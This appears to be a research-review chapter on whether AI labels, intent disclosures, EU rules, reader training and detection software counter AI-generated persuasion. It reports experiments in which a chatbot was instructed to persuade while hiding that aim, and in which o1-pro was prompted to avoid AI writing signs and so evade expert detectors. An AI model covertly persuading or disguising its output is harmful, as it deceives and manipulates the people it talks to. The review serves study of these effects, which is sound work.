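A notice on the nurse's post could spare the council member some of this guesswork. An AI-identity label states that AI made the content, or that the user is talking to an AI, so it is relevant to the origin judgement. An intent disclosure describes what a message or chatbot is trying to make its audience believe, and how, so it is relevant to the purpose judgement. On a post by one of the forty invented nurses, the label might read "AI-generated" and the disclosure "A consultancy published this to turn voters against data centres". With either notice, the reader would still have to check the $22 figure.

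### AI labels on written arguments

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes a political message less persuasive. They used GPT-4o to write messages in favour of four policies, including allowing colleges to pay student athletes, and corrected factual errors by hand. They chose issues on which few Americans hold firm views. Each of the 1,601 participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, read the message about it and rated it again. Some read that an "expert AI model" had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some read nothing about the author.

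The messages raised support by 9.74 points on average, and adding an AI label made no detectable difference. The label's estimated effect was +0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) from −1.7 to +2.0. The label may therefore have reduced the messages' effect slightly, but probably by less than a fifth. It also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

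Of the participants who saw the label, 94.6% correctly believed that AI was the author, compared with 31% of those who read nothing about the author. The message still persuaded participants who saw the label.

That is a defensible response to an argument that readers can weigh. Gallegos and colleagues didn't test personal testimony such as the nurse's post, and an AI label might well weaken it. They also described the AI as an expert, which few real labels would do.

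### Disclosing what a chatbot is for

In the last week of July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared both kinds of notice in one experiment. They drew 60 policy issues from the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly ones on which chatbots had been especially persuasive, and assigned one to each of 1,500 British adults. Participants rated the policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The survey presented the chat as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

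Everyone talked to the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, which had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge for at least ten seconds before the chat, and a banner above and below the messages throughout. The third group saw the badge too, but their card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and would not admit to persuading them. The card also included the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the first part of its instructions.

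| Notice | Average shift toward the chatbot's position |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had no meaningful effect. After adjusting for people's initial views, the researchers ruled out a change of more than about two points in either direction. The intent disclosure halved the shift, and the reduction was about as large on the less persuadable half of the issues as on the other half.

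Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's explanation is that the label told participants little they didn't already know. When asked whom they had talked to, 98% to 99% of participants in every group chose an AI chatbot, including the group that saw no label. In that group, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. This is convincing for chatbots, but it doesn't explain the earlier result from Gallegos and colleagues, whose label did tell most readers something new. A simpler explanation for both results is that people weighing an argument don't much care whether a machine produced it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also cite work by Boissin and others in which an AI was about as persuasive when people thought they were talking to a human.

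People care more about the speaker's intent. Participants who saw the intent disclosure were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, as the Persuasion Knowledge Model would predict. On a seven-point scale of this awareness, they averaged about 5.2, compared with about 4.6 for those who saw no notice. Since 4.6 is already above the midpoint, many people evidently had some suspicion that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and the disclosure made them more certain.

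The experiment can't show which part of the card caused the effect. The line about concealment may have mattered a great deal, since it exposed the chatbot as dishonest as well as partisan. If a campaign's chatbot openly admitted its aim, the card couldn't include that line, and the disclosure might hurt the campaign much less. Testing a version of the card without the line would show how much it mattered.

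The study was also limited to one model and one persuasive strategy, on issues the researchers chose because people's views on them were easy to move. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas in real life they could close the window. The disclosure may also lose its effect as people get used to it, just as they have got used to cookie notices.

A more serious problem is that the organisation using the chatbot can lie about the chatbot's purpose. The researchers wrote a true disclosure for their experiment, but a covert campaign would write its own and might describe a partisan chatbot as a neutral guide to energy policy. People who had learned to rely on disclosures could then be worse off than if there were none. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want disclosures to be binding and open to audit, so that an inspector could compare them with the chatbot's instructions. That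 comparison would expose the chatbot in their experiment, but it would miss a model that a company had trained to persuade.

### Better judgement or more resistance?

A smaller shift in opinion isn't necessarily better. Suppose half of a chatbot's arguments summarise the evidence fairly and half rely on a misleading selection of it. The table uses invented figures to show two ways a disclosure could halve their average effect on opinion.

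| Argument | Shift without a disclosure | With a disclosure, if people judge better | With a disclosure, if people just resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair summary | 12 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| Misleading selection | 12 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Average | 12 points | 6 points | 6 points |

A disclosure can improve discrimination, meaning that people get better at separating good arguments from bad ones, or it can change only their response bias, so that they discount every argument by, say, half. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not vary the quality of the arguments, so their result is consistent with either effect.

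They checked the chatbot's facts using the automated method from Hackenburg and colleagues, which found 12,681 checkable claims and rated 95.7% of them accurate, with little difference between the groups. So the disclosure mostly made accurate statements less persuasive. If a health ministry used such a chatbot to explain a vaccine, the same card might also weaken its sound advice.

But people can still have good reason to discount accurate claims. The researchers assigned the chatbot a position on each issue and told it to lead with the most compelling evidence for that position. A listener who learns this should trust the overall picture less, so some resistance is good judgement. Nobody knows whether half is the right discount, since that depends on what the chatbot left out on each of the 60 issues.

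Participants seem to have been thinking and not just getting annoyed. Those who saw the intent disclosure reported looking for flaws and mentally arguing back more than those who saw only the AI label. In the chats, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, about twice the share in the other groups. They also wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice. Anger was close to the bottom of the scale in all three groups.

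But people who look for flaws don't necessarily find real ones. Someone determined not to change her mind will also search hard for objections, and may accept bad ones. A better test would give some people a fair case and others a misleading one, with and without the disclosure, and measure whether the disclosure widened the gap in how people judged the two cases.

### What honesty costs a campaign

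The intent disclosure hurt the campaign's reputation as well as its persuasiveness. Participants who saw it rated the campaign's methods as less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect.

That second result seems to conflict with an experiment the same two researchers ran a few months earlier. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to name an issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The descriptions differed in whether a human or an AI chatbot would do the talking, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. No conversations took place. The table gives the differences on seven-point scales.

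| Rating | AI instead of a human (US / UK) | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | No significant difference in either | Not significant / −0.23 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | +0.19 / +0.27 | +0.87 / +0.79 |
| Acceptability | −0.58 / −0.55 | −0.50 / −0.57 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 / −0.31 | −0.30 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 / +0.50 | +0.42 / +0.56 |
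| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 / +0.48 | +0.38 / +0.40 |

On five of the six ratings, people marked a campaign down for using AI. They also marked it down separately for trying to persuade. The two effects didn't amplify each other, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected an especially strong reaction to a persuasive machine. In the UK, the effects partly overlapped on four of the ratings, so each lowered a campaign's rating less when the other was already present.

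The two experiments are compatible because they compared different things. In the earlier one, the description determined whether people thought of a human or a machine. In the later one, everyone talked to a machine and nearly everyone knew it, so any dislike of AI would have lowered the ratings in all three groups equally. People seem to object to a campaign's use of a machine rather than to the label itself. A label should therefore hurt a campaign most when its audience would otherwise have assumed a human was writing.

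People rated imagined encounters, and those who said they would avoid a campaign might not do so in practice. Even so, the results show that campaigns have an incentive to conceal their methods, because they stand to lose persuasive power and goodwill if they disclose everything but keep both if the concealment goes unnoticed.

### Labels on pictures and headlines

AI labels have more effect when people are judging whether something happened, because a picture is evidence of an event only if a camera recorded it. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that fact-checkers or journalists had already identified as misleading. Some saw the post without a label, and others saw it with one of several labels.

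Every label lowered belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, the "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations and the "Manipulated" label by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled reduced it by 0.34. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would like or share the post, perhaps because people also share things they find funny.

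However, every post in these experiments was misleading, so lower belief was always an improvement. The results therefore can't show whether labels also make people doubt accurate posts.

Experiments that include true items are less encouraging. Wittenberg and colleagues describe earlier work by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi in which an AI label made news headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false. Readers took the label to mean that AI had made up the entire story, but a reporter may have gathered the facts and used a model only to tidy the prose. A more specific label, such as "A reporter wrote this article and AI shortened it", might prevent this mistake, though readers would have to trust whoever wrote the label.

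Gallegos and colleagues found no drop in perceived accuracy when they labelled their messages. The results for headlines may differ because a headline gives readers almost nothing to judge except its source. The word "expert" in their experiment may also have helped maintain perceived accuracy.

*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026) reports that members of five focus groups found labels on AI-generated images helpful in principle but were wary of how companies would apply them. According to a summary in the CHI 2026 map, a guide to papers from a computing conference, the researchers' survey experiment found that people relied on the labels too much. Labels reduced belief in false claims with AI images, but they also made people more hesitant about true claims with labelled images and more ready to believe false claims with human-made ones. Participants in the experiment seem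 to have judged whether a claim was true partly by whether its image was AI-generated.

### What happens to everything without a label?

The last of those errors points to a wider risk that people may assume unlabelled posts are genuine when other posts have labels. Pennycook and others had already found this with fact-check warnings on headlines, and called it the implied truth effect. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether AI labels have a similar effect.

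In one experiment, 877 German Instagram users viewed 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six contained authentic photographs and six contained images generated or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images were labeled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each picture had really happened.

| Images | Change in perceived authenticity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
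|---|---|
| AI images with an "AI-generated" label | −0.091 |
| AI images with a "Misleading" label | −0.093 |
| All images without a label | +0.019 |
| Authentic images only | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images only | +0.011 (not significant) |

The two labels worked equally well, but this is weak evidence about whether their wording matters, because the smaller print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI. The direct effect was about 0.27 standard deviations, and the spillover onto unlabelled images was 0.057, about a fifth as large.

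The clearest gain from the spillover was for authentic photographs, where a gain was warranted, so the effect is less alarming than it first sounds. Taken at face value, the figures mean that labels widened the gap between people's ratings of real and AI images, and so helped people tell them apart overall. Pawelczyk and colleagues caution that their sample was too small to show whether unlabelled fakes gain less than real photographs, or don't gain at all.

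Whether this trade-off is worthwhile on a real platform depends on what share of fakes get a label. Suppose each labelled fake loses 0.09 in perceived authenticity and each unlabelled one gains 0.019, the average for all unlabelled images. Labels would then reduce total belief in fakes if they covered more than about 17% of them, and in the experiment they covered half.

This calculation treats all fakes as equally harmful and assumes that the spillover stays the same however many labels people see. But the people with the most to hide are the least likely to label their work. Most AI-assisted ads in the 2026 US midterms had no disclaimer, and a viewer used to seeing disclaimers on other ads might have found that reassuring. Labelling material verified as authentic could help, since Pennycook's team found that a "verified" label on some headlines removed the undeserved credibility that unlabelled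 ones gained.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required AI labels in many situations since 2 August 2026. The table covers the parts that relate to persuasion, following the current text on the European Commission's *Article 50* page.

| Who has the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| The provider of a chatbot | Design it so that users learn they are dealing with an AI | Where this is obvious to a reasonably observant person |
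| The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | Standard editing that doesn't substantially change the input |
| An organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| An organisation that publishes AI text to inform people on matters of public interest | Disclose that AI generated or altered it | Human review or editorial control, if someone holds editorial responsibility |

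Only the second duty had a delay. The European Union amended the Act in 2026 to give providers four extra months to mark the output of systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, which also lists a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

None of these duties requires anyone to reveal their purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list reducing deception and "manipulation at scale" among the aims of Article 50. Evidence from labelled images suggests that the article can help with deepfakes, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result suggests that it will do very little about persuasive chatbots. Their chatbot might not have needed a label, since there is an exception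 for obvious cases and nearly everyone recognised it as an AI. However, the Commission wants authorities to read that exception narrowly.

The duty to disclose should matter more where people don't suspect a machine, as on the Reddit forum where researchers secretly posted AI comments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their experiment doesn't cover labels in social media feeds. A label there would at least tell readers that a machine wrote the post, and would expose an invented trauma counsellor, even if the argument remained just as persuasive.

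The EU's law on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, comes closer than an AI label to disclosing a message's purpose. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, a political advertisement must be labeled as one and name its sponsor. If the advertiser uses personal data to target or deliver the ad, recipients must also get an explanation of the main criteria and logic used to select them. The regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest it as a better model for chatbots than the AI label.

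Their experiment only partly supports that suggestion. The card that halved the chatbot's effect contained the chatbot's instructions, which is far more information than a sponsor's name. Every participant knew a campaign was behind the chat, whether or not they saw a notice. Research on paid articles also gives reason for doubt, because most readers failed to recognise the articles as advertising even when they were labelled.

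If the town were in the EU, the consultancy that generated the forty nurses would probably have to label their posts about electricity bills as AI-generated. It could try to claim the exception for human review, but a quick spelling check wouldn't qualify, and someone would have to accept legal responsibility for publishing the posts, which a covert operation wants to avoid. The consultancy would more likely ignore the law and hope to stay anonymous. The website that hosted the posts would not be liable under Article 50, because the duty to label falls on whoever used the AI.

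A real nurse who asked a chatbot to shorten her post wouldn't need to label it, because the Act doesn't cover personal, non-professional use. The consultancy wouldn't need labels either if its staff wrote all forty posts themselves, because Article 50 applies only to AI.

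## Who judges better, and can it be taught?

Most posts carry no reliable label or disclosure, so much depends on the reader's own skill. Researchers have studied how well people recognise machine-written prose and how well they recognise manipulation, such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options. These skills are easy to confuse, but the first is a judgement of a text's origin, while the second is closer to a judgement of its purpose. On average, ordinary readers score little better than chance at recognising machine-written prose, though a few people could be very good at it without raising the average much.

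### Five readers who could spot machine prose

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to sort English non-fiction articles into human-written and AI-generated. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these, with the same title and subtitle and a similar length.

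Five people judged the first 60 articles. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did about as well as guessing. They caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, yet rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was right almost every time. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who also did well. Those four and the original expert went on to judge 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong only once.

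| Expert | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, told to seem human | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

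The five middle columns give the share of AI articles that each expert caught. The third expert took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and OpenAI's o1-pro used plenty of both. For the final batch, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the signs of AI writing that the experts had listed, and the third expert caught none of those articles. The experts' vote was still right because the other four seldom missed the same article. But a propagandist needs to fool only one reader at a time, because people usually read alone.

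The second expert's false alarms rose from none to 30% when the articles came from Claude instead of GPT-4o. This expert relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary and had never used Claude, which overuses different words. Knowing one model's style may therefore be little help in recognizing another's.

Vocabulary was the most common reason overall, appearing in 53% of the experts' explanations. They also mentioned sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), a lack of originality (24%) and quotations in which every speaker sounded alike (22%). The four inexperienced readers were suspicious of any fancy word, whereas the experts knew particular words that AI models often use, such as "testament" and "crucial". One expert noticed that the same names kept appearing, and 63% of the GPT-4o articles included an Emily or a Sarah.

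On average, the experts caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. If one article in ten were AI-generated, about 63% of the experts' flags would be correct, compared with 12% for readers as accurate as those the Georgetown team measured.

### Why a short post is harder

There are good reasons to expect worse scores on social media posts, and Russell and colleagues don't claim that their result applies there. They paid the experts $2 an article, which worked out at $15 to $30 an hour, so each article took roughly four to eight minutes. The experts also had to highlight evidence and write a paragraph defending each decision, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may spend a few seconds on a post.

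A post also contains less evidence than an article. If every sentence gives an equal and independent clue, discrimination (d′) grows with the square root of the number of sentences. The experts' average rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7. If their articles had 40 sentences, the same skill applied to a three-sentence post would give a d′ of 2.7 × √(3/40), or about 0.74. An expert with no leaning toward either answer would be right about 64% of the time. This is a rough guide, because real clues aren't equal or independent. But the nurse's post has no quotations, invented names or uplifting conclusion for an expert to examine.

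An older experiment is consistent with this. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) asked young American adults to judge whether AI had written news items of about 50 words, half of which were by GPT-3.5. Accuracy averaged 57%, and people recognised longer AI items more often than shorter ones. The best tenth of participants were right more than 70% of the time. If everyone had been equally able, luck would have taken the top tenth to only about 64% over the 96 items each person judged, so some people really were better.

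People who were better at telling AI text from human writing tended to do well on a test of abstract puzzles. Chein and colleagues call this relationship strong, but a person one standard deviation above average on the puzzles had a d′ only about 0.17 higher. Empathy made no difference. Heavy users of smartphones and social media were more likely to mistake AI text for human writing, so time spent online doesn't seem to teach the skill.

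Professional knowledge of a subject isn't enough to reliably tell AI writing from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of experiments on this, includes one in which university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. The lecturers knew what a good thesis looks like, but a chatbot can produce something similar.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on expert readers with 2026 models. The closest recent test, by a team that includes all three original researchers, is *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). It found that the best current AI systems could still recognise machine-written text very reliably. Such text therefore still differs recognisably from human writing, but people may not notice the differences that AI systems do.

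Human experts would at least have to keep updating their knowledge. The statistician Alex Reinhart once found that ChatGPT used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. He told WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that some such patterns have become weaker or disappeared in newer versions. People are changing how they write too. Jenny Campbell, a Reddit user, was accused of using AI about a dozen times within five months. She stopped using dashes and began making deliberate mistakes in her writing.

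### Learning from immediate answers

If frequent users learn by seeing many examples, a short course of examples might help other people. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested this with 254 Czech speakers, mostly young and highly educated. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person and GPT-4o had each written a continuation of the same text. About half of the participants learned after each choice whether they had been right, and the others learned their results only at the end.

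Those who got immediate answers were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the others (a d′ of about 0.55 against 0.19). The 65.1% includes their early mistakes. If they improved steadily at the rate Milička and colleagues estimated, they went from a little over half right at the start to about three-quarters right at the end, although their scores varied erratically from one pair to the next.

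The answers didn't change average confidence, which was a little over 4 out of 7 in both groups. But participants without answers did worst when they felt most certain, scoring below 50% at the top of the confidence scale. Those with answers were usually correct when they were highly confident. This closer match between confidence and accuracy may be the more valuable result, since people are most likely to accuse someone when they feel sure.

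Participants made some of their errors because they tended to assume that the more readable passage was human, but they found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Seeing the answers weakened this assumption without anyone having to explain that it was wrong.

Earlier training had helped less. Dibia mentions an experiment with GPT-3 text in which instruction raised accuracy only to about 55%, and seeing the correct answer after each choice did not help the people who judged Airbnb and dating profiles for Jakesch and colleagues. The Czech participants had the advantage of comparing two passages side by side. They also practised on only one model, and nobody tested them a month later or on another model's text, so they may have learned little more than GPT-4o's habits in Czech.

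People who used AI more often did no better in the Czech experiment. This may not contradict the findings of Russell's team, because the Czech survey measured only how often people used language models. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day gets much less practice than an editor who rewrites its prose for a living. The success of five editors also doesn't show how many others would fail.

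### Inoculation against manipulation

Lessons about manipulation usually use inoculation, an idea borrowed from vaccination. The teacher warns people that someone may try to manipulate them, then shows them a weakened example and explains the trick. Earlier lessons of this kind prepared people for particular arguments, while newer ones explain general manipulation techniques in the hope that people will recognise them in messages on any subject.

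Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, made five inoculation videos of about 90 seconds, each on one manipulation technique. The videos used funny, nonpolitical examples, including a clip from *Family Guy*. In six experiments, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The table shows how much, in standard deviations, the inoculation videos widened the gap between people's ratings of manipulative and neutral posts in the first five experiments.

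| Technique | Recognising the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| False choices | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

People clearly learned to name the techniques, but their trust and sharing changed less. The researchers counted distrust of manipulative posts as success, even though those posts weren't necessarily false. By that standard, doubting an accurate but emotional warning about smoking would count as good judgement.

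The team also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, they asked some viewers one question about which technique a headline used. One headline implied that people could have either better schools or less street crime, but not both. Across 22,632 answers, viewers did better than similar users who hadn't seen the videos by at most about 4.5 percentage points. That improvement is small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply.

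### Better judgement or general suspicion?

Critics of inoculation have focused on *Bad News*, a free online game that more than a million people have played. Players run a fake news operation and win followers by impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and using four other techniques. In the first evaluation, players rated false headlines as less reliable after the game than before, but they would also do this if the game had made them suspicious of all headlines.

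*Re-examining the bad news game* collects analyses that separate discrimination from response bias. The table gives some of their results in standard deviations. A positive number in the last column means players became more inclined to call any headline false.

| Experiment | People | Change in discrimination | Shift toward "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019 | About 14,200 | +0.17 | +0.40 |
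| Online, 2020 | 198 | +0.09 (not significant) | +0.47 |
| Online, 2021 | 118 | +0.12 (not significant) | +1.40 |
| Online, 2022 | 1,216 | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.37 |
| India, 2023 | 1,002 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Indian participants, 2025 | 150 | −0.04 (not significant) | +0.10 (not significant) |

The large gain in India in 2023 may have come from an easier second set of headlines, since everyone saw one set before the game and another after it. In the 2025 experiment, the critics used the same headlines but swapped the sets for half of the participants, and the gain disappeared. Their test was small, however, with only two true headlines in each set. Another team's data, reported in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, also showed more suspicion and little or no improvement in telling true from false.

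Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination, and that neither made people more suspicious overall. Two of these researchers, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, had also helped make the videos, but their argument should still be judged on its merits.

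The two sides may disagree less about discrimination than they seem to. Nearly all the changes that the critics list for *Bad News* are positive, though most are below 0.2, and combining many experiments can reveal a small gain that no single experiment is large enough to confirm. The game therefore most likely produces a small but real improvement. The disagreement about suspicion is harder to resolve, because several of the game's shifts toward "false" are large. Other inoculations may avoid this problem. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at recognising false statements against climate action, and no worse at judging true ones.

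There may be little room to improve people's ability to tell true news from false. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined experiments with 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people already rate true news as much more accurate than false news that fact-checkers have exposed, by 1.12 standard deviations. Many people who share false stories may not be thinking about accuracy.

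### Using the lesson in a feed

Five experiments by Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, support that explanation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people spot emotional language but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people did get better at telling true from false when a reminder about accuracy came before the video.

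Participants in those experiments had to judge each headline, which people scrolling through a feed don't have to do. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, had 3,832 people scroll through a simulated feed and interrupted them partway with either the emotional-language video or an unrelated one. When the feed contained real tweets, the emotional-language video made essentially no difference to what people liked or shared. It reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when every post came from the invented set about emotional language. The effect disappeared when the feed also included invented posts that used other techniques.

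Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tested the lesson on Twitter itself. They aimed video advertisements at lists of 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what those users posted. But only about 7.5% of the people on the lists may have seen a video. If the lesson had cut some kind of post by 10% among those who saw it, the average across everyone would have fallen by only 0.75%, so the result is very weak evidence about whether the lesson works. The researchers also cite evidence that the effect of this video fades within 48 hours.

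### Tips for spotting fakes

Media-literacy tips are shorter than inoculation and are often just a list on one screen. Facebook's list, for example, has advised people to be sceptical of headlines. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* describes earlier studies in which such tips helped people judge political news, with benefits that lasted several weeks. In the paper's own study, people given tips became more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news.

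*Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) compared two kinds of tips in a study of 1,012 American adults. The general tips were to be sceptical, notice one's emotions and check whether images were authentic. The specific tips were to look for signs of AI images, such as extra fingers and garbled lettering. Participants then rated 20 true headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

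| | No tips | General tips | Specific tips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | 4.35 | 3.84 | 3.62 |
| Belief in true headlines | 4.90 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| Gap between them | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Typical d′ | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in both true and false headlines by about half a point, so they mostly made people more suspicious. The specific tips helped people tell true headlines from false ones, but they lowered belief in true headlines as much as the general tips did. If 5% of the headlines in a feed were false, the general tips would reduce total belief in true headlines about 18 times as much as total belief in false ones, and the specific tips about 13 times as much. The specific tips will also go out of date as image generators stop making the mistakes they describe.

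### Does one skill help with the other?

The specific tips may have helped people judge truth only because every false headline in that experiment had an AI image and every true one had a real photograph. Someone could judge the headlines correctly by looking only for extra fingers, but the same habit would lead them to doubt a true story that a newspaper had illustrated with an AI image.

Other evidence suggests that the skills are largely separate. People who judged GPT-3's tweets recognised falsehoods very well but did no better than chance at identifying who had written the tweets. Learning to spot emotional language didn't, by itself, help Pennycook's participants judge truth. It would probably help even less against the most persuasive chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, which relied on facts and figures instead of emotion.

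Someone who recognises machine prose might notice that forty supposed nurses share the same favourite phrases, a useful clue that one person is behind them all. This skill wouldn't help her spot a troll farm whose staff write everything by hand, and it might lead her to accuse a real nurse of being fake because she asked a chatbot to shorten her complaint.

A direct test would teach one group to spot AI-written text and another to spot manipulation, then give both groups both tasks. The test posts should include honest messages written with AI and manipulative ones written without it, so that nobody could succeed at one task by doing the other.

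Practice with immediate answers may teach people to recognise machine prose and hidden purposes better than lists of warning signs do. *Re-examining the bad news game* cites an experiment in which learning from examples markedly improved people's ability to recognise AI-generated faces, and others in which adding such exercises to *Bad News* slightly improved discrimination. A teacher can generate as many examples of machine prose as she likes and always knows the answers. To teach people to recognise hidden purposes, she would need campaigns that investigators have already exposed, or advertisements whose sponsors are on record. Practice wouldn't help with a sentence like the councillor's about the meals programme, because its wording gives no sign of its purpose.

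## Can software find what readers miss?

A reader usually sees one post at a time. Software can compare thousands of posts, along with their timing and the accounts behind them, so it may find signs of a campaign that aren't visible in any single post.

### One text

Some programs estimate whether AI wrote a text, and others whether the text is trying to persuade. Authorship detectors do much better than most readers. According to *AI-generated language remains systematically distinguishable from human communication*, software could tell real users' posts on three social media platforms from imitations by nine models that anyone can download. But Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite evidence that detectors misclassify short texts more often. The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on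 the base rate, as it does for a reader.

Detecting persuasion is a separate task. For *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) built Persuaficial, a collection of about 65,000 texts, to find out whether AI makes persuasion harder for software to recognise. They started with human texts in English, German, Polish, Italian, French and Russian that earlier researchers had marked as persuasive or not. The English ones came from news articles, diplomats' posts on X and debates on r/ChangeMyView. Four language models then produced four versions of each persuasive text: a paraphrase, a subtler version, a more forceful version, and a new text based on a short factual summary of the original.

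The same four models also served as detectors. The researchers asked each one whether a text was persuasive and scored the answers with F1:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A perfect detector scores 1. Half the texts in each test were persuasive, so a detector that labeled every text persuasive would score 0.67. The table gives the results for English news.

| Detector | Human original | Paraphrase | Subtler version | More forceful version | New text from a summary |
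|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

AI persuasion was easier to detect than human persuasion when it was overt, but harder when it was subtle. Across all the English texts, F1 was about 10% higher for the new texts and 5% higher for the forceful versions, but 20% lower for the subtle ones. The pattern was the same in the other five languages.

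Every column uses the same human-written non-persuasive texts, so a detector's score differs between columns only because of how many persuasive texts it caught. GPT-4.1 Mini caught fewer than half as many subtle versions as human originals.

In the AI columns, a machine had written every persuasive text and a person had written every other one, so a detector could have scored higher by reacting to machine style rather than to persuasion. The paraphrases suggest this didn't happen much, because they were also machine-written and detectors scored about the same on them as on the originals.

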